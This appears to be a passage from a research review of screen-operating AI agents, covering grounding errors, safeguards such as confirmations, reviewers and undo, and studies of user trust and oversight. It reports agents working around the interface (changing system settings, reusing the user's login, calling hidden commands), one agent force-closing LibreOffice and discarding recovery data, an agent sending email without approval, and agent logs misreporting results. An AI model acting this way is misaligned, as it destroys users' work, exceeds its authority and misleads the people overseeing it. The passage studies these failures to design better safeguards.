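The researchers also examined what GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 did when the normal route failed. The table shows in how many of the 108 tasks each model used a given way around the visible interface:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Changed system-level settings or software | 6 | 35 |
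| Forced a program to close | 11 | 12 |
| Changed a program's internal data directly | 6 | 1 |
| Called a site's hidden commands | 6 | 3 |
| Reused the user's login for its own requests | 7 | 5 |
| Any of these | 27 | 45 |

The totals count behaviour whether or not it caused harm. System changes account for most of the gap between the two models, and many of them may be harmless on a test machine. Forced closures are easier to judge. While making a presentation, GPT-5.5 ran into trouble with LibreOffice and repeatedly used a command that closes every LibreOffice window. When the program then offered to recover the files that had been open, the agent clicked Discard and confirmed the choice in a second prompt.

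On a test machine this did no harm. On the employee's computer, the same command could have closed a half-written report, and the two clicks could have destroyed the only copy of the unsaved changes. The agent found both buttons easily. It logged the step as "Discarding recovery dialog", so it apparently understood the message and treated it as an obstacle.

### Asking before an irreversible step

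The most common safeguard is to make the agent ask before it sends, buys or deletes something. OpenAI tested Operator on 607 tasks with risky actions, and it asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases that called for it. OpenAI estimates that confirmations cut the risk from mistakes by about 90%. That is so close to 92% that OpenAI seems to have assumed users always spot the mistake when asked. If users spotted half, the reduction would be about 46%.

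OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), published six months later, reports a similar overall rate of 91.0%, which OpenAI considers an underestimate. The agent asked more often for the most serious actions, with rates of 100% for financial transactions and changes to access permissions and 99.9% for high-stakes messages.

Confirmation works well against errors that the user can recognise from the question. "Send this to Anna Berg?" is useful if the employee meant Anna Bergman. Confirmation works badly against misread values, because the agent writes the question from its own reading. Someone who doesn't remember the hotel bill could approve "Submit the hotel claim for €134.50?" even if the amount is wrong. Showing the receipt next to the amount would help more than asking twice.

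Relying on the agent to ask first also fails when it misclicks. An agent that aims for "Save draft" but hits "Delete claim" won't ask, because it didn't plan to delete anything. The portal's own confirmation dialog would still appear, which is a good reason not to let agents dismiss such dialogs freely.

Each question takes some of the employee's attention, and the agent may wait idle until the employee answers. OpenAI's watch mode takes more attention, because on sensitive sites such as email the agent pauses whenever the user becomes inactive or leaves the page. If the agent needs 15 minutes for a claim and the employee has to watch, delegation saves at most five minutes.

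### Looking at the target again

Checking again just before the click, as the critic by Lee and colleagues does, is the natural way to prevent stray clicks. It catches clicks that would miss, targets that have moved and, if the label is legible, selection of the wrong control.

A second look at the click target has to include enough of the surrounding screen. A close crop around a calendar cell shows only "14", so a click in the wrong month would pass the check. The second look also can't catch a wrong amount, because the agent still clicks the correct field.

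The check adds one model call for every action it covers. Checking every action in a 300-action workflow would add 300 calls, so it makes sense to reserve the check for buttons such as Submit, Send and Delete, and for anything close to them.

A reviewer can judge whether an action is acceptable as well as whether it hits the target. OpenAI's Auto-review, which can refuse an agent's actions, cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of bad outcomes on the safety benchmark from 22.0% to 4.3%, but Astra's only from 2.4% to 1.8%. The reviewer evidently helps much less when the agent already has few bad outcomes, though it may still be worth having to catch the rare ones.

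### Undo and checks of the final state

Undo reduces the time lost to an error, but only once someone has noticed it. Suppose the accounts department lets employees reopen a submitted claim, so that an error wastes 60 minutes instead of 180. At 10% failure, unchecked delegation would then take 6 minutes on average, exactly as long as delegation with a perfect check. For a company that runs its own portal, a "reopen" button may be easier to build than a more accurate agent.

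But the protection has to be out of the agent's reach. LibreOffice's recovery data was a form of undo, and the agent discarded it. A backup that the agent can't delete is safer, though it needs storage and some setup, and it can't take back an email that someone has read.

The best remedy for misread state is to check the final state by opening the saved claim and comparing it with the request and the receipts. If the agent mistakenly cleared the "Paid personally" box instead of ticking it, the saved form will show an empty box. The check will also reveal a wrong month, a missing attachment or a claim that is still in the draft folder.

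An automatic check takes no employee time, but it can miss wrong values. StateAct's checker caught only about 11% of the imperfect results that reached it. At a 10% failure rate, a four-minute human check has to catch at least 25% of errors, or it will take more time than it saves. The check has to compare the form with the receipt, because a checker that only confirms that the form is complete and consistent will accept the agent's mistake.

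Checking the claim also won't reveal a leaked key or a closed document elsewhere on the computer. The simplest protection is to give the agent a separate account or machine with only the files it needs. The employee then has to move files in and out, and the agent can't do tasks that depend on anything else.

### Handing back control

Sometimes the agent should stop and return the work. In the delegation example, an unfinished claim takes up at most 20 minutes of the employee's time, while an unnoticed error takes up 180. The agent should therefore return the claim whenever the chance of an error is above about 11%. If the employee could resolve the doubt by answering a one-minute question, the agent should ask whenever that chance is above 0.6%.

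These thresholds assume that the agent can estimate its own chance of error. It often can when the page doesn't respond, two receipts conflict or a button is missing, but not when it misreads a digit or picks the wrong coordinates with high confidence. Handing back control therefore helps only when the agent detects a possible error, and other safeguards are needed for the rest.

According to OpenAI, Astra can ask the user a question in Codex and continue with the parts of the task that don't depend on the answer. If the user doesn't reply, it makes sensible assumptions where appropriate but waits for an answer before making consequential decisions. Asking therefore delays work less, provided that the agent correctly judges which decisions are consequential.

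One run in *OSWORLD 2.0* shows how well handing over work can go. An agent filling in an application for a student visa document completed all nine questionnaires, then noticed that the applicant's bank certificate showed $12,000 while the programme cost $18,000. It stopped before the signature and asked for a new certificate. When the simulated user supplied one, the agent noticed that the file was in a hidden folder and had the same account number and deposit date as the old one, so it asked again before going on. In weaker runs of the same task, agents submitted the application with the evidence still missing.

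## How perception errors affect user trust

The time calculations for the expense claim assumed that the employee knows how often the agent fails. In practice, the employee has only an impression, based mostly on the errors that have been discovered. Perception errors can make the agent seem more or less reliable than it is, because some are easy to see as they happen and others leave no visible trace.

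### Trust, reliance and reliability

In their 2004 review *Trust in automation*, Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, or what the person lets the agent do. Reliability is a property of the agent that a tester can measure without asking users.

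How much users rely on an agent depends only partly on trust. An employee with a deadline may submit a claim form without checking the agent's work, despite having doubts about the agent. Another employee may trust the agent but still fill in the form by hand because explaining the task would take longer. A company therefore can't use a trust survey to determine how many claims go out unchecked.

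Trust is calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Lee and See use the cruise ship Royal Majesty as an example of too much trust. Its crew didn't step in when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. They also describe paper-mill operators who trusted automatic controllers too little and rejected them, even though the controllers could have helped.

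When an agent is much better at some things than others, users need the right level of trust in each function as well as overall. Lee and See use the term functional specificity for trust that distinguishes between a system's functions. An employee with that kind of trust would leave the agent to press the portal's large, labelled buttons but check the amounts it reads from crumpled receipts.

Users waste time when they trust an agent too much or too little. In the earlier example, where the agent fails on 5% of claims, an employee spends an average of 5 minutes per claim with a perfect check, 9 with no check, and 20 without the agent. Giving up on the agent wastes more time than not checking its work, unless an unnoticed error takes more than about 400 minutes to sort out. Giving up would save time compared with a perfect check only if the agent failed on more than 80% of claims.

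### Giving up after visible errors

Users' first impressions depend partly on luck. If 200 employees try this agent, about ten will see it fail on their first claim, and some of them may never try a second.

In *Are We There Yet?*, Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues (2026) followed eight blind people who used a screen agent for three weeks. The agent ran on GPT-5 and worked from screenshots and the accessibility tree. Participants chose their own tasks in 12 desktop programs, most often Word, Excel, PowerPoint and OneNote. They issued 1,258 commands, and the agent completed 52.5% of them.

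Grounding errors occurred in 147 of the 597 unsuccessful attempts (24.6%), or about one in nine of all commands. Besides missed clicks, these errors include cases where the agent invented a control or looked for one in the wrong place, such as expecting "Protect Document" under Word's Home tab instead of Review. An attempt could have several kinds of error, so better grounding alone might not have made all 147 succeed.

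The participants couldn't check the screen by eye. A screen reader presents an interface piece by piece, so finding out what an agent has changed can take much longer than a glance. This is worse when the agent leaves a command half-finished, as it did with about 34% of them. When a participant asked for Arial at size 14, for example, the agent sometimes changed the font but not the size. In another case, it reported that Word had no custom margin setting, although it did.

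In interviews, some participants said they had stopped attempting some types of task after repeated failures. Trouble with advanced formatting in Word led some to avoid similar work in OneNote. This could be under-reliance, but it may also have been sensible, since GPT-5 tended to apply Word's procedures in OneNote, where they sometimes failed. The study had no sighted group, so it can't show how much the difficulty of checking the agent's work contributed. Some participants also kept the agent away from banking and passwords, possibly for reasons unrelated to its errors.

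Frequent users of AI agents seem fairly tolerant of failures, though most of these users are not using screen agents. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) searched 163,487 Reddit posts, many from communities about coding, for cases in which an agent had handled a task in a way the user didn't expect. They found 6,623 such failures and sorted them into 23 categories. Then 73 experienced users each rated scenarios for five of the categories. People who had experienced a failure rated it 0.6 points less serious, on a five-point scale, than people who only thought it plausible. They were also about 0.9 points more willing to keep delegating.

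Perhaps people learn to work around familiar failures. But the researchers recruited frequent agent users, so anyone who had given up after a bad experience was unlikely to take part. They also excluded failures caused purely by a lack of ability, so they would count a false report about a misclick but not the misclick itself.

False reports may be especially damaging. *ReUseIt* (2025), which presents a system for building reusable web-agent workflows, concluded from two participants' comments in its user study that trust can collapse when an agent misreports its own behaviour. A perception error can easily cause such a report. If the agent misreads the form and concludes that the receipt is attached, it will tell the employee so, and an employee who later finds the attachment missing cannot know that this was an honest mistake. Microsoft's study of drags and drawing also argued that unreliable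 handling of rare interactions limits trust, but it measured only accuracy.

### Ceasing to check

An employee who notices only some of the errors will underestimate how often the agent fails. If the agent fails on a fraction f of claims and the employee notices a share v of the failures, then

apparent failure rate = f × v

If the agent fails on 10% of claims and a quick look at the form catches one error in five, the agent seems to fail on only 2% of claims until the accounts department starts sending back the other faulty ones weeks later. The employee may decide that checking isn't worth four minutes, and then has no reason to try a better check, such as comparing the form with the receipt.

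Even people who check an agent's work can miss a lot. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 participants, of Magentic-UI, Microsoft's web-browsing agent. The agent displays its plan, a description of each action, and screenshots. In the first study, employees of a large technology company used it for three tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, and ten of the 12 attempts at this task ended with a wrong result.

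Another task was to put a pizza in an online shopping cart. One participant also asked for garlic puffs and fries. The agent's log reported three items in the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart contained only two. The participant could have caught the error by looking at the cart in the browser, but the log made that seem unnecessary.

In the later studies, participants judged whether an agent's finished answer was right. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent had followed a reasonable process. Judging the process is a poor way to catch perception errors, because the process can look reasonable even if the agent misread a digit.

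Watching the agent while it works has its own difficulties. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, studied page designs that manipulate people, such as a box already ticked to share personal data. Each of 22 participants did eight tasks alone and supervised eight more by watching recordings of OpenAI's Operator. They could pause a recording, let it continue to approve what the agent was doing, or skip it to object. The table shows how often people avoided the manipulation in six of the 16 tasks:

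| Manipulative design | Working alone | Supervising Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful option already selected | 33.3% | 80.0% |
| Confusingly worded question | 45.5% | 81.8% |
| Pressure to disclose data | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Important information hidden | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Unnecessary registration | 40.0% | 25.0% |
| False signs of popularity with others | 100.0% | 90.9% |

According to the paper's text, supervision helped in 14 of the 16 tasks, but the detailed results show an improvement in ten, a tie at 100% in four, and a decline in two. Each percentage comes from only about 10 to 12 people, so the two declines may be due to chance. Supervision may not account for all of the improvements either. Operator had avoided most of the manipulations by itself in an earlier test, and participants often objected as soon as it did something unexpected, which protected them even if they hadn't spotted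 the manipulation.

The interface showed the agent's text on one side and its actions on the other. Eight participants described switching between the two, and they often missed actions because the screen changed too quickly. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice. Several looked only at what the agent had selected. One said of the other products on a page, "I did not even see other ones." Participants reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of supervised tasks and 59% of solo tasks, but the difference could be due to chance.

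Similar problems occur outside screen work. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites a small study in which software engineers became less engaged as a task went on, and interviews in which developers described spot-checking an agent's work instead of reviewing it fully. It also cites a comparison of ways to supervise computer-use agents, in which the choice of method had more effect on how often users were exposed to problematic actions than on their ability to correct them.

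Users may find the most serious errors hardest to notice. Across Mittal and colleagues' 23 categories, participants tended to expect the failures they rated as more serious to be harder to notice, with a correlation of −0.61 between seriousness and noticeability. These ratings are opinions about written scenarios and do not measure what people caught. People's memories are also an unreliable guide, since only 36 of the 73 participants could describe a specific failure of this kind before seeing the scenarios.

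### Wrong output or overstepped authority

Some errors may damage trust because the agent acted without permission, even if the result was good. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer science students used OpenClaw for five everyday tasks. The agent worked with files and email instead of navigating a screen. The students rated the agent on five-point scales after each task.

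The students' trust depended on the task. When OpenClaw wrote an email to a professor and sent it without showing it to them first, trust averaged 3.10, compared with 3.80 to 3.95 on the other tasks. Their wish to approve actions in advance averaged 4.65, compared with 2.40 to 2.85 on the others. All 20 students objected to the missing preview, including one who had told the agent to send the email. The task of checking which file to hand in for a grade had higher stakes but drew no such reaction, probably because the students could verify the answer before acting on it.

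Pochampally and colleagues call this "delegation regret", meaning that the user accepts that the agent did the work competently but wishes it had asked first. The experiment can't fully separate regret from disappointment with the result, because the email task also had the lowest success rating, 3.70, compared with at least 4.30 for the others. Everyone also did the tasks in the same order, and the study tested only one agent. Still, many students praised the email but objected to the agent sending it, which is hard to explain by poor output alone.

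A misclick can make an agent seem to have overstepped its authority. If the agent aims for "Save draft" but clicks "Save and submit", it has made a perception error, but the employee sees that it submitted a claim without permission. If the students' reaction is typical, this would harm trust more than a mistyped amount that the employee could still correct.

### Trusting the agent and still checking

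People can trust an AI system highly and still check its work. In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati, 2026), 56 participants, mostly computer science and engineering students, judged an AI system's answers to questions about short videos. The system had to interpret images but didn't operate a screen. After each of seven answers, participants rated their trust from 0 to 4 and chose how they would handle a similar task in future.

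In the 392 trials, participants chose to use the AI and verify its work 58.7% of the time, reject its help 29.1% of the time, and delegate fully 12.2% of the time. Even when their trust rating was 3 or 4, they kept control in 79.3% of trials, but most of those ratings were 3s. At the highest rating, they chose full delegation in 27 of 64 trials (42%).

These were stated intentions, and participants never had to do the checking because the future task never came. An employee with 30 claims to file might intend to check every one but check only five. The odds of choosing a stronger form of delegation rose by about 22% with each trial, although trust showed no similar trend. This result is exploratory, and fatigue could explain it as well as growing familiarity could. But if the same happens at work, a company that monitors only trust ratings could miss a decline in checking.

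### What people prefer when they compare agents

*Computer Agent Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) let people set tasks for pairs of unnamed screen agents. Both agents worked on identical machines, and the user watched recordings and chose the better agent. The results cover 2,201 votes by 1,058 users on 12 agents, most of them from 2025.

Correctness was the strongest predictor of which agent users preferred. When both agents got the task right, users didn't consistently prefer the faster one or the one that took fewer steps. Agents that asked one or two questions were preferred more often than those that asked none or many. Among 100 cases examined more closely, users sometimes preferred an agent that failed but had understood the request, made useful progress or tried to correct its mistakes. A misclick that the agent visibly corrects may therefore barely hurt a user's opinion of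 the agent.

The users who voted also labeled whether each run was correct, so the labels can miss silent errors. If an agent typed €134.50 instead of €184.50 and the user didn't notice, the run would count as correct and the agent might win the vote. The study also measured preference rather than trust. The two highest-ranked agents, both Claude models, were correct only about 52% of the time, so a user could easily prefer one without trusting either.

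The agent CoAct-1 often worked through code, and some of its errors didn't show in the recordings. Wang and colleagues think these hidden failures reduced users' trust. This effect is hard to separate from that of the failures themselves, because CoAct-1 also often used code when clicking would have worked better.

### Whether perception errors cause the loss of trust

No published experiment appears to have varied an agent's grounding errors, kept everything else the same and measured trust. The claim that better grounding would make people trust agents more is therefore an inference. Grounding errors cause some failed tasks, and failed tasks seem to affect which agents people prefer and what they are willing to delegate, but the evidence for these steps comes from different people using different systems:

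| Study | System | Participants | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | Screen agent, in a browser | 12 in each of three studies | Finding errors, confidence |
| Tang and colleagues | Screen agent, recorded | 22 | Avoiding manipulative designs |
| Kodandaram and colleagues | Screen agent, on Windows | 8 | Task results, interviews |
| Wang and colleagues | Screen agents, recorded | 1,058 | Preference between two agents |
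| Mittal and colleagues | Agents in general, often for coding | 73 | Ratings of described failures |
| Pochampally and colleagues | General agent, using files and email | 20 | Trust, wish to approve actions |
| Chiatti and colleagues | AI that answers questions about videos | 56 | Trust, intended delegation |

The closest result comes from the video study, in which 13 participants were in groups that saw answers with deliberate errors. Their odds of choosing a stronger form of delegation were about 83% lower than other participants' after adjustment for trust and other factors, but this estimate is very uncertain. The researchers also added errors only for people who joined later and didn't assign people to groups purely at random.

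*Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026) describes a study design in which participants read simulated records of a week with an agent and rate their trust at days 2, 4 and 7. The agent's work is always correct, and only its respect for the user's wishes varies. An experiment on grounding could adapt this design by keeping the agent within its authority and varying its accuracy instead. The agent would file a series of expense claims, with no errors for one group, visible and repaired misclicks for a second, and silent misreadings for a third. The researchers would need to record both trust ratings and whether participants opened the receipts, because a silent error might do the most damage without changing trust.

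### Displays that help people judge an agent

A good display should reduce people's trust in the agent when it is wrong, not just increase trust overall. In their third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Compared with the original display, participants found errors faster (by about 0.65 standard deviations), but their accuracy hardly changed (0.18). When they missed an error, they were considerably more confident that the agent was right (0.85). These estimates are rough because the study had only 12 participants, but they suggest that a display shouldn't be judged by how confident people feel.

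The video study found a similar problem when it let some participants inspect and edit a diagram of the people, objects and events that the AI had identified. All 28 interacted with the diagram, and 16 edited it. The diagram was associated with more willingness to delegate, but not with a closer match between trust and delegation. The groups were small and uneven, so even the link to willingness to delegate is tentative.

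Highlighting the next target is a simpler option. The agent could draw a frame around "Save and submit" shortly before clicking it, so that an employee who wanted "Save draft" could step in. Tang and colleagues recommend putting such marks on the page itself, which would reduce the need to look back and forth, but they didn't test them. People in their study already tended to look only at what the agent had chosen, and a highlight might strengthen that tendency. Highlighting also requires someone to be watching, but eight of the 12 participants in the first Magentic-UI study wanted to leave the agent running and do something else.

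Stated uncertainty would suit those people better, because they could return and check only the doubtful claims. Its value depends on whether the agent is uncertain about the right things. Suppose an agent makes errors in 10 of 100 claims and flags 10 claims for a perfect four-minute check. Using the earlier costs, the total time is:

| Errors among the flagged claims | Time for 100 claims |
|---|---|
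| 1 of 10, no better than chance | 1,680 min |
| 5 of 10 | 1,040 min |
| 8 of 10 | 560 min |
| Check all 100 claims instead | 600 min |

The flags save time compared with checking everything only if they catch about eight of the ten errors. That is a high standard, because a model can give the wrong coordinates with great confidence, as UI-TARS 1.5 did on plain grey images. A specific remark, such as "the second digit on the receipt is blurred", would be more useful than a general confidence score because it tells the employee where to look.

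The harness can show before-and-after evidence even when the agent has no doubts about its action. For the "Paid personally" box, it could show two small cropped screenshots, one without the tick and one with it, next to the agent's statement that it ticked the box. In the pizza task, a picture of the cart beside the log might have exposed the missing item. Mittal and colleagues recommend that the system supply screenshots or short replays after a task so that users don't have to rely on the agent's account. Participants in the *ReUseIt* study also wanted the agent's messages tied to what was happening in the interface.

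Programmers can already review a list of every line an agent changed. One participant in Mittal and colleagues' study habitually did this before accepting an agent's work, instead of trusting its summary. An expense form could have a similar list of changed fields, with each amount next to the part of the receipt it came from. The employee could then compare €134.50 with €184.50 without opening a file. But if the agent picks the wrong receipt, the two amounts will match and the claim will still be wrong.

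Of these displays, before-and-after evidence looks the most promising for misread values and states, mainly because people can check the screen or document directly. None of the studies tested whether it improves calibration. Magentic-UI linked its actions to screenshots and people still missed errors, so the evidence probably needs to appear beside the claim it supports rather than in a long record that users must search.

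For a blind user, the same evidence has to be in words, such as "Paid personally: was ticked, now empty". Software can produce that line from the accessibility tree, without relying on the agent's account, if the program exposes the checkbox's name and state. If an old portal doesn't expose them, a model would have to describe the change from the screenshot, and it could repeat the agent's mistake.
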